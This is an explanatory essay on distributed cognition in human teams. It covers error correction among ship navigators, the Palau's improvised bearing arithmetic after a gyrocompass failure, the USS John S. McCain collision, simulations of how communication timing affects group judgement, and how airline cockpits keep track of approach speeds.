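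The evaluator is an expert who, if put to work at the chart or the sights, might prevent some mistakes but would have less attention left for catching other people's. Keeping the evaluator out of the work may mean more mistakes and more corrections. It can also delay the corrections, because the evaluator judges the finished product instead of checking each step. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify these trade-offs, so their observations can't show whether a team of ten does better with an evaluator or with another person doing the work.

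People may also become less careful when they know that someone is checking their work. *Team-Based Operation of Safety-Critical Programmable Systems*, which uses incident reports to study teamwork, warns that individuals may rely on colleagues to correct their mistakes, and that co-workers can distract one another and make an individual's error worse. An evaluator who trained in the same jobs as the plotter can quickly diagnose a beginner's error, but may have learned the same bad habits.

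### Mistakes that train the next crew

A ship's navigation team has to include beginners, even though they make more errors, because experienced navigators leave and less experienced people replace them. A school can teach the individual skills, but Seifert and Hutchins argue that people generally have to learn on the job how to work together. They conclude that some error is unavoidable even when nobody is tired or careless. The psychologist Donald Norman had advised designers to make mistakes less likely, easier to discover and easier to undo. Seifert and Hutchins add that a team should be able to learn from its mistakes.

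In one example, a novice had to work out how far west a ship could go and still be back in harbour at 16:00. It was noon, and the ship was already directly west of the entrance. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour. A more experienced sailor pointed out that if the ship kept going west to that mark, it wouldn't be back in time.

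Suppose the ship was 10 miles out at noon, making 10 knots, and due back at 16:00. The novice's mark would be 40 miles from harbour, so the ship would reach it at 15:00 and get home at 19:00. The right method is to set aside the hour needed to get back from the present position and spend half of the remaining three hours going further west. The ship then turns round at 13:30, 25 miles out, and gets back at 16:00. The experienced sailor could see from the mistake that the novice knew how to use the dividers and the scale but had not allowed for the time needed to reach the turning point.

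Corrections can teach the people who overhear them, including those who will later have to correct others. UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 6*, a reading guide to the book's chapter on learning, also describes *scaffolding*, in which an expert does part of a task and prompts a novice through the simpler steps. One of its study questions is why some errors might be better than none. Part of the answer is that a team that never made mistakes would get no practice in finding and correcting them.

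*Collective Failure*, a review of research on errors in teams, similarly describes the effects of errors on performance and learning as paradoxical. The navigation study makes learning from error plausible, but Seifert and Hutchins did not test whether sailors who received more corrections became better navigators. Some corrections they saw were only complaints or orders to do better, often from someone too busy with their own job to explain. When nobody notices a mistake, the novice doesn't learn from it, and repeating it may make it more likely to happen again.

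## What happens when an instrument fails?

The navigation team's bearings normally depend on the gyrocompass. While Hutchins was aboard the *Palau*, the steam plant failed as the ship came through the narrow entrance to San Diego harbour, and the ship lost its propulsion and then its gyrocompass. It kept moving but could no longer stop itself by running the engines astern, so the officers needed frequent fixes, which the team could no longer make in the usual way. They anchored the ship safely about 25 minutes later. In the meantime, the plotter and the recorder had to calculate each bearing, and Hutchins documented how they did it.

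### The extra arithmetic

Ships also carry a magnetic compass. According to *Compasses*, a chapter of the government's navigation handbook, it becomes the primary compass as soon as the gyrocompass loses power. The sights on the *Palau* could still measure a landmark's *relative bearing*, its direction clockwise from the ship's bow. The plotter needed the *true bearing*, measured from true north, which is the sum of four numbers:

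true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

The compass heading is the direction of the bow according to the magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and navigators read it from the card beside the compass. Variation corrects for the angle between magnetic north and true north, and they find it on the chart. Both corrections are positive to the east and negative to the west.

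Suppose the compass heading is 312, the deviation is 2 degrees east, the variation is 14 degrees east and a lighthouse has a relative bearing of 075. The sum is 312 + 2 + 14 + 75 = 403. Subtracting the 360 degrees of a full circle gives a true bearing of 043.

Each sum takes three additions, so three landmarks take nine. But the first three numbers are the same for every landmark in the round. If someone adds them once and keeps the result, 328, each landmark needs only one more addition, and the total falls to five: two for the shared part and three for the landmarks. For a second landmark with a relative bearing of 130, adding 130 to 328 gives 458, or a true bearing of 098.

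This only works if the numbers are added in the right order. Someone who first adds the compass heading to the relative bearing gets 75 + 312 = 387. The final answer will be the same, but 387 can't be reused for the next landmark.

Reusing the stored total can also cause an error when the ship is turning. If the bow swings by half a degree a second and a sailor takes the last bearing ten seconds after someone read the compass, the stored 328 is 5 degrees off. For a landmark 2,000 yards away, that moves the line of position by about 174 yards. The team can still use one total during a turn if it reads the compass and all three relative bearings at the same mark. If it can't, each bearing needs its own compass heading. The pair could then add only the deviation and variation in advance, for seven additions in all, as long as the turn is too small to change the deviation much.

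### Thirty lines of position

The team arrived at the five-addition method after what Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, calls a "rather chaotic search" through different ways of doing the sum and dividing it up. He returned to the incident in *Cognition in the Wild*, where he follows the calculation from one line of position to the next.

The two sailors had different parts of the sum. The plotter got the heading from the magnetic compass, while the recorder got the relative bearings from the sailors at the sights. For the first 15 lines of position, they often began with whatever number one of them had in mind or had just heard from the other. The order of the terms therefore kept changing, so they had no regular subtotal to save.

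After the twelfth line, the plotter could no longer keep up with the mental arithmetic and got a calculator. During the sixteenth, the plotter gave it to the recorder and dictated what to add. Hutchins found that the pair were neither faster nor more accurate with the calculator. He thought the calculator mattered because it changed how each of them related to the task. The plotter now had to say the terms for the recorder to enter, whereas a person adding in their head can take them in any order without saying so.

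The crew also left out the deviation for the first 24 lines of position, until they realised that the omission was causing large errors in some of their results. Deviation varies with the heading, so leaving it out could matter much more on some headings than on others. On a steady heading, it turned all three lines by the same angle, as a faulty gyrocompass would, so it was also a common-cause error.

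Some time after the thirtieth line, the pair began to add the compass heading, deviation and variation consistently and to keep the result for the whole round, so they only had to add each relative bearing to it. The sum was now divided in the same way as their information, since the plotter had the compass heading and the recorder had the relative bearings. During line 42 they started to call the saved number the "total".

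### Did anyone plan it?

Hutchins argues that nobody designed the final arrangement, although he says it looks like something a good designer would have produced. Each sailor adjusted to the immediate problem, such as having too many numbers to remember or waiting for a number that the other had. Those adjustments changed what the other had to do next, and the division of labour grew out of them. On his account, the team as an organisation found the solution first, and its members may have learned it afterwards.

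The word "total" is the best evidence for this in the sequence. A sailor who had worked out in advance that one number would serve for three landmarks would probably have needed a way to refer to it when explaining the plan. But the pair had been saving the number for several lines before the name appeared. The gradual change also fits his explanation, since a plan would more likely have changed the order of the terms and the division of the work at the same time.

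Recordings capture what people say, though, and people under pressure don't announce every idea. Someone who adds 312, 2 and 14 repeatedly may notice that the answer is always 328 and start reusing it without saying so. That would be a conscious discovery by one person, but on tape it could look the same as an unplanned adjustment.

Another possible explanation is that a trained navigator remembered the method. The compass heading, deviation and variation add up to the ship's true heading, and adding a relative bearing to the true heading is a standard way to get a true bearing. The sailors' use of the word "total" is slight evidence against this explanation, because it names a step in a calculation rather than a ship's direction.

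Conscious thought certainly explains part of what happened. The plotter deliberately handed over the calculator, and the pair put the deviation back because they recognised an error. Hutchins accepts that reflection produced some of the changes, and his stronger claim is mainly about how the sailors divided the thinking between them. The claim is plausible when limited in this way. It shows how a group could reach a sensible arrangement without a planner, but one incident can't show how often this happens.

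It also doesn't show that working without a plan is better. If someone had written "328" at the top of the page before the first bearing, with a note to update it whenever the heading changed, the pair would have avoided about 40 additions over ten rounds and included the deviation in the sum from the start. The navigation team got through its disorderly period because the ship stayed out of danger until that period ended.

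Bazerman points out that the improvised procedures soon settled into a new routine. The sailors still had their ranks, their places on the bridge and a fix to produce, and the crisis changed only part of the job. Hutchins later looked for other sources of this resilience. *Robust Embodied Navigation*, a short project description, outlines a new analysis of his ship videos, based on the hypothesis that teams cope with disturbances partly through the way navigators use their bodies in the work.

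### The USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait when its helmsman reported that he could not steer. The destroyer turned left into the tanker's path, and the collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the steering had not malfunctioned but was under the control of another station on the bridge.

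The ship had touch screens for steering and speed, and the crew could move control between several stations. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering moved from one to the other. Miller, Rose and colleagues, investigating for the news organisation ProPublica, found that the captain had come to distrust the system after months of false alarms. It had issued 63 alerts that August alone. He often ran it in backup manual mode, which he believed gave more direct control, and he ordered that mode again at about 04:35 on the night of the collision. In backup mode, sailors at one station could take over the steering without anyone else's agreement. The designers allowed this so that sailors elsewhere in the ship could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

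About 45 minutes later, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed. He ordered a second sailor to take over the speed at the neighbouring station, the *lee helm*. During the change, control of the steering moved to the lee helm too. The helmsman, the lee helmsman and the sailor supervising them all denied touching anything that could have moved it. The NTSB concluded from the system's digital logs that somebody had transferred it by accident, probably at the lee helm.

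| Time | What the sailors did | Station with the steering | What they believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 05:20:39 | Began moving control of speed to the lee helm | Lee helm | The helm still had the steering |
| 05:20:39 | The helmsman announced a loss of steering | Lee helm | The steering had failed |
| Soon afterwards | The lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller shaft | Lee helm | Both shafts were slowing |
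| 05:23:01 | A sailor at the stern pressed the override button there | Stern | The stern was taking over |
| Seconds later | A sailor on the bridge pressed the button there | Helm | The bridge button sent control to the stern |
| 05:23:27 | The stern station took control again | Stern | The stern had control |
| 05:23:58 | The ships collided | Stern | |

The destroyer had needed some right rudder to hold its course. With steering at the lee helm, nobody was applying any, and the ship began to drift left. The lee helmsman then unknowingly made the turn much sharper. The controls for the two propeller shafts had been *ganged*, so that moving one moved both, but the link was lost during the transfer. When an officer ordered a lower speed, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft, and the right one stayed at a setting for 20 knots. The Diplomat (2017) noted that this mismatch lasted for more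 than a minute.

### What the displays showed

Each sailor's screen showed which station had control of the steering. Miller and colleagues describe the indicator as a small box of green text, slightly larger than ordinary print. The helmsman and the lee helmsman both missed it. The captain looked at another display, which showed the rudders at zero, and could not understand why the ship was turning.

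The mismatched propellers should have been easier to notice. According to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, investigators who visited a similar destroyer could see the propeller displays from almost anywhere on the bridge. The NTSB found that nobody on the *McCain* was checking how the lee helmsman carried out orders. The touch screens also made the mismatch harder to see or feel. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the board's argument that an operator can see a mechanical throttle's position and gets immediate feedback through the hand.

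The first step in the emergency procedure was to press a large red button at the helm, which would have returned steering to that station. The NTSB concluded that this would probably have prevented the collision. But many of the crew, including the helmsman, believed that the button sent control to the stern. The officer in charge of the watch skipped the step because she thought it was unnecessary when the system was already in backup manual mode. A sailor on the bridge pressed the button more than two minutes later, which took control away from the sailors at the stern, who had just gained it.

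### What the Navy changed

The investigators disagreed about how much of the blame belonged to the crew. The Navy named complacency, overconfidence and a failure to follow procedures as the main causes in its findings, which are reproduced in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017). The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* instead gives the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to poor training and inadequate procedures. The board also found that the design of the touch screens had made the crew's errors more likely. The written instructions support the board's view because, according to Soule, they had no steps for moving engine control between bridge stations and no warning that some actions unlinked the throttles.

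The board's seven recommendations included written procedures for transferring control and for linking the throttles, proof that sailors could carry them out, and standards for rest, according to gCaptain. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* adds that the board wanted crews to use the computer-assisted steering modes, in which one station can't take control alone. The Navy sent new instructions to all its destroyers and later required captains to certify that their crews could transfer the controls. It also planned to fit physical throttles and simpler screens, converting 32 existing ships over seven years. Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) said that Navy ships now had to broadcast their identity and position in busy waters, which the *McCain* had not been doing.

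One of the new instructions required that, whenever a crew used the system, one sailor steer and another control the speed. The captain of the *McCain* had ordered the same arrangement. It was a reasonable idea, but he had not discussed it with the crew beforehand, and they had to make the change among other ships with little practice.

Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes four later incidents of similar confusion, in which crews reported losing their steering although the equipment had not failed. Navy ships use more than 20 different types of control console, so a helmsman who is expert on one ship may not be on the next.

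### Why one team adapted and the other did not

The *Palau*'s team knew that the gyrocompass had failed and the magnetic compass still worked, so they had to switch from one to the other. The *McCain*'s crew mistakenly thought their steering had failed and tried to recover it, but no amount of ingenuity could help until they found out which station had control of the steering.

Seifert and Hutchins listed access, knowledge, attention and perspective as the conditions for noticing an error. The *McCain*'s displays gave the crew some access, but the crew lacked the knowledge and attention to use it. Both the lee helmsman and the sailor supervising the controls had recently come from a ship with a different system. The chief petty officer responsible for training them had received at most an hour of instruction. Senior sailors on the *Palau* had usually done the jobs of the people they supervised,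 but on the *McCain*, rank and experience at sea were poor guides to who understood the console. Many of the crew were also tired. The 14 people on watch had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24.

More people might have helped, but only up to a point. The captain had put off calling the larger team that the Navy uses in confined waters, against the advice of senior officers, so that his sailors could sleep another hour. An extra person watching the lee helm could have spotted the mismatched shafts, but someone who shared the common misunderstanding of the red button could also have pressed it at the wrong moment.

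The plotter and recorder also had many chances to try again. Each bearing required a new sum, and a poor method slowed them down or put one line in the wrong place. The crew of the destroyer *McCain* had three minutes and 19 seconds between the helmsman's call and the collision, and each mistake made the next one harder to correct. Saving the total left less work for both sailors on the *Palau*, but the *McCain* crew's adjustments conflicted. Two people in different parts of the ship pressed the same kind of button to solve the same problem, and the second undid what the first had done.

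The captain's use of backup manual mode was a local adjustment that captains of other ships had also made. It helped with the false alarms they could see, but it also removed a safeguard, and they had no reason to notice the loss until somebody moved the steering by accident. Hutchins's account of how a crew can arrive at a good arrangement without planning it applies equally well to a dangerous arrangement, which may appear successful for months.

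Over the nine hours after the collision, the *McCain*'s crew plugged holes, pumped out water, cut trapped shipmates free and kept the ship afloat, so the collision does not show that they were unable to adapt. They could see where the water was coming in and whether the pumps were lowering it.

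## Does more communication make a crew judge better?

The *McCain* helmsman's mistaken report of a steering failure spread quickly from the bridge to the stern.

On the *Palau*, the phone circuit limited what could spread in this way. A spoken "zero four seven" sounds the same whether the bearing taker is sure of the landmark or has guessed between two towers. The plotter, who can't see the shore, judges that number against the chart. Hutchins turned his observations of the team's communication into simple hypotheses and explored them in a computer simulation, which he describes in chapter 5 of *Cognition in the Wild* and in a 1991 chapter, *The Social Organization of Distributed Cognition*. He reached the "surprising" conclusion that more communication is not always better.

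### A crew of small networks

Each simulated person is a small network of hypotheses. Suppose a sailor sees another ship's lights at night. "It is coming towards us" fits with "the gap is closing" and conflicts with "we are looking at its stern". Positive links join hypotheses that fit together, and negative links join those that conflict. The network updates step by step until it settles on a consistent set of hypotheses. One piece of contrary evidence may then have little effect, because the accepted hypotheses support one another. Hutchins uses this to represent *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes.

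To simulate communication, Hutchins connected the networks, so that one person's belief in a hypothesis adds support for the same hypothesis in another person. Gavetti and Warglien (2015), in *A Model of Collective Interpretation*, built on this design and used a simple all-or-nothing rule. Let *s* be +1 if a person accepts a hypothesis and −1 if they reject it. Then, for hypothesis *i*:

new *s*ᵢ = the sign of [ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ + *h* × (the sum of the other people's *s*ᵢ) ]

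The first term adds up the support from the person's own other beliefs, where *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between hypotheses *i* and *j*. The second adds up everyone else's opinions, multiplied by *h*, the weight people give one another. If a sailor's own beliefs support a hypothesis by 2 and three shipmates reject it, the total is 2 − 3*h*. The sailor keeps the hypothesis when *h* is 0.5 and gives it up when *h* is 1.

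In Hutchins's simulation, a network's starting beliefs, the evidence it can see and the links between its hypotheses determine where it settles when there is no communication. *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), a page of extracts from the chapter, adds that differences in any of these can lead people to different interpretations if communication isn't too rich. Hutchins also varied who communicated with whom, how persuasively and when.

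### Two sailors and a set of lights

A smaller calculation shows why timing matters. A lookout and a plotter have to decide whether another ship is approaching or moving away. Each has a *lean* between −1, certain that it is moving away, and +1, certain that it is approaching. The ship is in fact approaching, but both sailors start with the wrong idea, the lookout at −0.2 and the plotter at −0.4. The lookout can see evidence worth +0.2 in every round. The plotter is looking at the chart and sees none. In each round:

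new lean = old lean + evidence + *c* × the other person's old lean

A lean can't go beyond −1 or +1. Persuasiveness, *c*, is 0.5 when the sailors talk and 0 when they don't.

| After round | Lookout, talking from the start | Plotter, talking from the start | Lookout, talking from round 5 | Plotter, talking from round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
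| 4 | −0.51 | −0.90 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 6 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the plotter and lookout talk from the start, the plotter's opinion exactly cancels the lookout's evidence in the first round. The lookout's unchanged doubt then makes the plotter more confident, and this greater confidence outweighs the next piece of evidence. After six rounds, both are certain of the wrong answer. If they wait until round 5 to talk, the lookout has seen enough to persuade the plotter, although they take eight rounds to agree.

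In this example, the pair ignores the evidence because each sailor treats the other's opinion as new information when it partly reflects their own. Neither has a confirmation bias. The lookout would follow the evidence if left alone, and the plotter has no evidence to follow. The pair can also reach the right answer if they talk from the start but are half as persuasive (*c* = 0.25), though they then need 14 rounds.

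### What happened in the simulations

Hutchins restarted his simulated community several times, making its members more persuasive each time. Groups moved faster towards one of two interpretations, though not all towards the same one, and then responded only slightly to further evidence. He compares the extreme case to a collective mind in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which he thinks would be more prone to confirmation bias than any individual.

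*Quaker Decision Rule* (2020), another set of extracts, gives his argument for a period apart before discussion. Suppose each person can attend to only one part of the scene, chosen at random, and more of the scene supports the best interpretation than any other. On average, more people will see evidence for the best interpretation than for any other. If they form a view before they talk, the group tends to settle on the interpretation the evidence supports. If they communicate intensively from the start, it settles on the one nearest to their average starting belief.

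If nine people judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of them will be right about 73 per cent of the time. The group does better than one person but is still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Smart and Shadbolt (2012), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Team Sensemaking*, tested how the timing of communication affected four simulated agents that had to decide whether an animal was a cat or a bird. The evidence favoured a cat (total strength 1.7, against 0.7 for a bird), but each agent received different parts of it. Without communication, two agents chose the cat, one chose the bird and one remained undecided. When they communicated in every cycle, all four quickly settled on the bird. They also settled on the bird when they communicated only in the first five of 30 cycles, but when they waited until cycle 16 to communicate, the results were much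 the same as without communication.

This result supports Hutchins on early communication, but the researchers had given every agent an initial expectation of seeing a bird, with a strength of 0.5. The four agents' expectations added up to 2.0, more than all the evidence for the cat. The group therefore followed its shared expectation, and a group that started without one might have done better. Late communication preserved the disagreement but didn't produce a correct consensus, so a team that had to act would still have needed a way to decide.

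Gavetti and Warglien's results are more favourable to communication. They simulated four people with three familiar situations in memory, each made up of 12 features, and gave them reports in which each feature had up to a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. They ran each combination of error rate and *h* 10,000 times. At the highest error rate, all four people reached the right interpretation in fewer than half the runs when they didn't communicate. With a moderate *h*, the group made almost no errors even when the reports were quite unreliable, because people who had the right information about a feature corrected the others. As *h* rose further, the group still agreed every time but was more often wrong.

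Their measure makes separate judgement look worse than it is, because a run counts as a success only if all four people are right. If four people judge independently and each is right 80 per cent of the time, all four will be right in only 41 per cent of cases, but at least three will be right in 82 per cent.

The best value of *h* depended on the problem. With a 15 per cent error rate, it was 0.3 for familiar situations and 0.8 when every situation was new, because people had to listen to one another more before they would give up a familiar pattern that didn't fit. When some reports were missing but none were false, communication always helped. Much of the fix cycle is like this. The plotter needs three bearings to draw the lines, and withholding them would prevent a fix without protecting anyone's independent judgment. Sharing an early opinion about which tower the sailor is looking at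 is riskier.

### Scientists who hear less

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem among researchers who share their results. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) found that a simulated community of scientists could be more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results, though it took longer to reach a conclusion.

His model is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, in which people repeatedly choose between options and learn about one only when someone tries it. Suppose a new treatment cures 51 per cent of patients and the old one cures 50 per cent. A doctor who gives the new treatment to ten patients has about a 35 per cent chance of seeing four or fewer recover. If every doctor hears about that result immediately, they may all return to the old treatment, and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct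 them. With fewer connections, some doctors won't hear about it and will keep testing the new treatment.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, replied that the benefit of fewer connections disappears when the model's settings change. They also questioned whether such models can guide real communities. The benefit might have a narrow range because misleading results become rare when the new treatment is very effective. If the treatment cures 80 per cent of patients, the chance of four or fewer recoveries in ten falls to about 0.6 per cent. The doctors then lose almost nothing by sharing all their results, and they agree sooner.

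In a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman accepts that diversity matters mainly when the problem is hard. Communities can preserve diversity in other ways, for instance if some members start with unusually strong opinions or have some confirmation bias. *Mandevillian Intelligence* argues more generally that individual shortcomings can sometimes help a group. A stubborn sailor who is wrong about the lights may still be useful if the stubbornness keeps someone checking them. But Zollman warns that these ways of preserving diversity delay agreement, and that some can split a community into opposing camps.

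The simulated people in Hutchins's model settle on an interpretation and discount evidence they still have, whereas the scientists in Zollman's bandit model stop producing evidence. A navigation team could make either mistake. It might dismiss a depth reading that doesn't fit the plotted position, or stop taking bearings on a landmark after one odd result.

### Reaching a decision

The crew of a ship in a channel has to reach a decision even if its members disagree. Hutchins used his simulation to compare several ways of doing so. If everyone has to agree, a crew whose members formed firm, conflicting interpretations before talking may never decide. Showing a stubborn person the contrary evidence directly sometimes helps, but in the simulation it could also leave that person with no coherent interpretation.

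A majority vote avoids the deadlock. *Demographics of Conceptual Space* (2020), also taken from Hutchins's chapter, notes that people often regard voting as a quick way to reach the result that more discussion would have produced. The two results can differ because a vote doesn't measure how strongly people hold their views. Suppose three sailors lean towards "moving away" at −0.1 each and two lean towards "approaching" at +0.8 each. The vote is three to two for "moving away", but their leanings add up to +1.3, so further discussion could well favour "approaching". Whether that would be a better judgement depends on whether the two confident sailors had seen more than the others or were only more confident.

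Another solution is to let one person decide. In *Communications' Role in Hierarchy* (2020), Hutchins distinguishes between an authority who hears the others' interpretations and one who doesn't. If those interpretations never reach the authority, they can't affect the decision. He gives the example of a ship collision in which somebody had understood the situation correctly but the person in charge never learned of that interpretation. In the better arrangement, everyone reports to the authority and not to one another. The authority then follows the overall weight of their opinions and may change interpretation as those opinions change.

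This keeps the reports independent only if the authority doesn't speak first. Zollman's review describes experiments in which group estimates shifted towards the initial guesses of the people with the most connections. On a bridge, the most connected person is likely to be a senior officer whom everyone can hear.

Even perfectly rational people can mislead one another if they speak in turn. In one of the review's examples, each person privately draws three marbles from a bag, then says whether they think the bag holds more red or more blue. Suppose the first three people say "red" and the fourth has drawn two blue and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels or outweighs the fourth person's draw, so the fourth should also say "red". Everyone afterwards reasons the same way, so the later announcements add almost no information. The whole group can be wrong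 even when the marbles, taken together, point to the right answer. In laboratory versions, real groups also failed to make full use of their information. A crew could avoid the problem by having people write down their judgements before anyone speaks.

Hutchins sees a basic trade-off between indecision and error. A group considers more interpretations when many people have a say in what it believes, but it may never settle on one; when a few people decide, it settles sooner and is more likely to disregard evidence against its choice. He suggests that most organisations have some way of ending disagreement because constant indecision can be worse than an occasional mistake. Groups that need both exploration and agreement often have their members work separately first and compare conclusions afterwards. The members of a team that needs a fix every three minutes have little time to work separately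 unless they start before the ship reaches the channel.

### From simulated crews to real ones

In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a review of the book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that the simulation's network models "really do nothing for the argument." One can explain the danger of early agreement without a computer, but the simulation helps support Hutchins's claim that groups have cognitive properties of their own. By changing only the communication, he could make the same simulated people behave as a more biased group.

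It shows that this can happen, but not how often. Gavetti and Warglien acknowledge that nobody knows what their settings correspond to in real life, so nobody can say whether a phone circuit has an *h* of 0.3 or 2. The simulated networks can only push one another towards a conclusion, while real sailors can also ask for reasons and bring in new evidence. A plotter who doubts a bearing can ask the bearing taker to look again, and colleagues who overhear may know something useful.

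Experiments with people give the idea some support. Hutchins cites a 1982 study by Buckhout in which witnesses' joint descriptions of a suspect were more complete than their individual ones but contained significantly more incorrect and stereotyped details. Hutchins says only that communication in a real community could "perhaps" be rich enough to produce the bias in his simulation. Zollman's review also reports several experiments in which people searching for a good solution sometimes did better as a group when they saw less of one another's work. These were laboratory tasks, and none of them tested a trained crew steering a ship with instruments and a hierarchy of ranks.

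## How does a cockpit remember its speeds?

An airliner's manufacturer works out how fast the plane should fly as it comes in to land, but the pilots need the right numbers at the right moments. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins follows those numbers through the cockpit of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet. Pilots call setting the approach speeds a "killer" item because a crew that misses it can have a fatal accident. Hutchins never saw a crew miss it on the flights he observed.

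### Why the speeds depend on weight

An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight. Below a certain speed they *stall*, abruptly losing lift, and the aircraft drops even with the engines at full power. To fly more slowly, the crew extends panels called *slats* from the front of the wings and *flaps* from the back, making the wings larger and more curved.

In steady flight, the lift has to equal the aircraft's weight, *W*:

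*W* = ½ρ*V*²*SC*

Here ρ is the density of the air, *V* the speed, *S* the area of the wings and *C* a number that depends on their shape and their angle to the air. *C* has a maximum for each setting of the slats and flaps, so each setting has a lowest possible speed. Extending the flaps lowers that speed by raising *S* and the maximum of *C*. The lowest possible speed rises with the square root of the weight, so an MD-80 that lands at 128 knots at 122,000 pounds would need about 133 knots at 132,000 pounds.

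For each flap setting, the manufacturer gives a *minimum manoeuvring speed*, safely above the stall. Extending the flaps early would keep the aircraft well above this minimum, but fast air puts a heavy load on the flaps. One airline therefore instructs pilots in its manual to extend them close to the minimum speed for the current setting. The landing speed is also a compromise, because a faster aircraft is easier to control in the air but harder to stop on the runway.

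### One landing

In Hutchins's example, the *pilot flying* controls the aircraft, and the *pilot not flying* handles the radio, systems and checklists. Airlines now usually call the second role *pilot monitoring*.

About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot not flying looks at the fuel panel, where a display gives the aircraft's weight as 121,600 pounds. A booklet of speed cards has a page for roughly every 2,000 pounds, and the pilot opens it at 122,000. That card lists eight speeds. The crew will mark four of them:

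- 227 knots, the minimum with slats and flaps in
- 177 knots, the minimum with only the slats out
- 152 knots, the minimum with the flaps at 15 degrees
- 128 knots, the landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees

The pilot not flying props up the card where both pilots can see it, a few inches below the weight display, and says the speeds aloud. The pilot flying repeats them. Each pilot then slides four *speed bugs*, small markers on the rim of the airspeed dial, to those speeds.

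Ten to fifteen minutes later, the aircraft begins to slow down. As the needle nears the bug at 227, the pilot flying calls for the slats. The pilot not flying checks that the speed is right for the slats and moves a handle to the matching label. Some airlines require both pilots to confirm that the slats are out before the speed drops below 227. The crew extends the flaps in the same way, as the needle approaches 177 and then 152. Splitting the job lets the pilot flying keep both hands on the controls, which Hutchins thinks was the original reason for the split. It also means that a second person looks at the speed before the slats or flaps move.

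On the final approach, the checklist includes the item "flight instruments and bugs". Each pilot compares the bugs on one dial with those on the other and with the card. At 500 feet the pilot not flying might say "plus four, seven down", meaning the aircraft is four knots above its target speed and descending at 700 feet a minute. After the crew sets the final flaps, the same pilot speaks up whenever the speed is more than five knots from the target. The pilot flying, who has to watch the runway and the descent path, can then hear about the speed instead of looking at the dial.

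| Medium | What it holds | How long it lasts | Who has access | What an interruption does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight display | The current weight | It changes as the engines burn fuel | Both pilots | Nothing |
| Speed card | A weight and its speeds | The print lasts for years, the choice of page for one approach | Both pilots | Nothing, once the right page is open |
| Speech | The speeds, one after another | A second or two | Both pilots, if they are listening | A radio call can mask a number |
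| A pilot's memory | Some or all of the speeds | Unknown | That pilot | Other numbers can displace the speeds |
| Speed bugs | Four positions on a dial | Until someone moves them | Both pilots, most easily on their own dials | Nothing, once the pilot has set them |

### From arithmetic to looking

With the bugs in place, a pilot only has to see whether the needle is close to a mark. Otherwise the pilot would have to remember 152, read the needle's position on the scale and compare the two numbers, while talking to air traffic control and watching for other aircraft. The bugs also divide the dial into regions, each of which goes with a setting of the slats and flaps. The dial doesn't label those settings, so the pilot still has to know what each region means.

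A fifth marker, the orange *salmon bug*, sits inside the dial and shows the target speed the crew has set for the automatic throttle. At landing speeds, its base spans about ten knots of the scale, so for a target of 132 knots it covers roughly 127 to 137. If the needle points to any part of the base, the speed is within five knots of the target. The pilot not flying can therefore tell, without subtracting, whether to speak up.

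The designers had not planned for pilots to use the marker's shape this way. An engineer who wrote the specifications for the airspeed dial of the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that they gave a width for the marker's tip but none for its base. On the drawings, the engineers made the base just fit between the scale's large ticks, which are ten knots apart, so that the marker would be easy to find and would not hide more than one large tick at a time.

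### Whose memory is it?

Hutchins argues that the speed bugs, the card and the pilots together remember the speeds, and that the memory belongs to the cockpit. He counts this as memory because the crew creates information inside the cockpit, keeps it there and uses it later to decide what to do. He objects to the common description of speed bugs as memory aids because they don't improve the pilots' own memories, just as a shopping list doesn't improve a shopper's.

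Whether to call this memory is partly a choice of words. The evidence is incomplete for the more substantial claim that most of the remembering happens outside the pilots' heads. The pilots read, say, hear and set the speeds within a few minutes, so they may well learn them. Hutchins suspects that they partly do, but he had no measurements of how well or for how long they remember them. An experimenter could test this by covering the dials in a simulator halfway through the descent and asking the pilots for the four speeds.

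Even if the pilots knew all four speeds, Hutchins's account would explain why they could safely forget them. Pilots can follow the procedure without remembering any of the numbers, as long as they know what the bugs stand for and which flap setting goes with each. Remembering the numbers perfectly does not make up for forgetting those pairings.

The bugs also let the crew do some of the work early. Half an hour before landing, the pilots have time to look up a weight and are close enough to the airport to predict how much fuel will be left. If they did it much earlier, the prediction would be slightly worse, though one card more or less changes the landing speed by only about a knot. If they waited until the aircraft was slowing down, they would be searching a booklet during the busiest part of the flight. A bug is a good way to keep the result until it is needed because it stays where the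 pilots set it, however often they are distracted, though this means a wrong setting also stays in place.

### How many independent copies?

When the crew finishes, the landing speed is on the card and on two dials, and two crew members may also remember it. Hutchins calls this a "surprisingly redundant system". How well the copies protect against a mistake depends on where it occurs.

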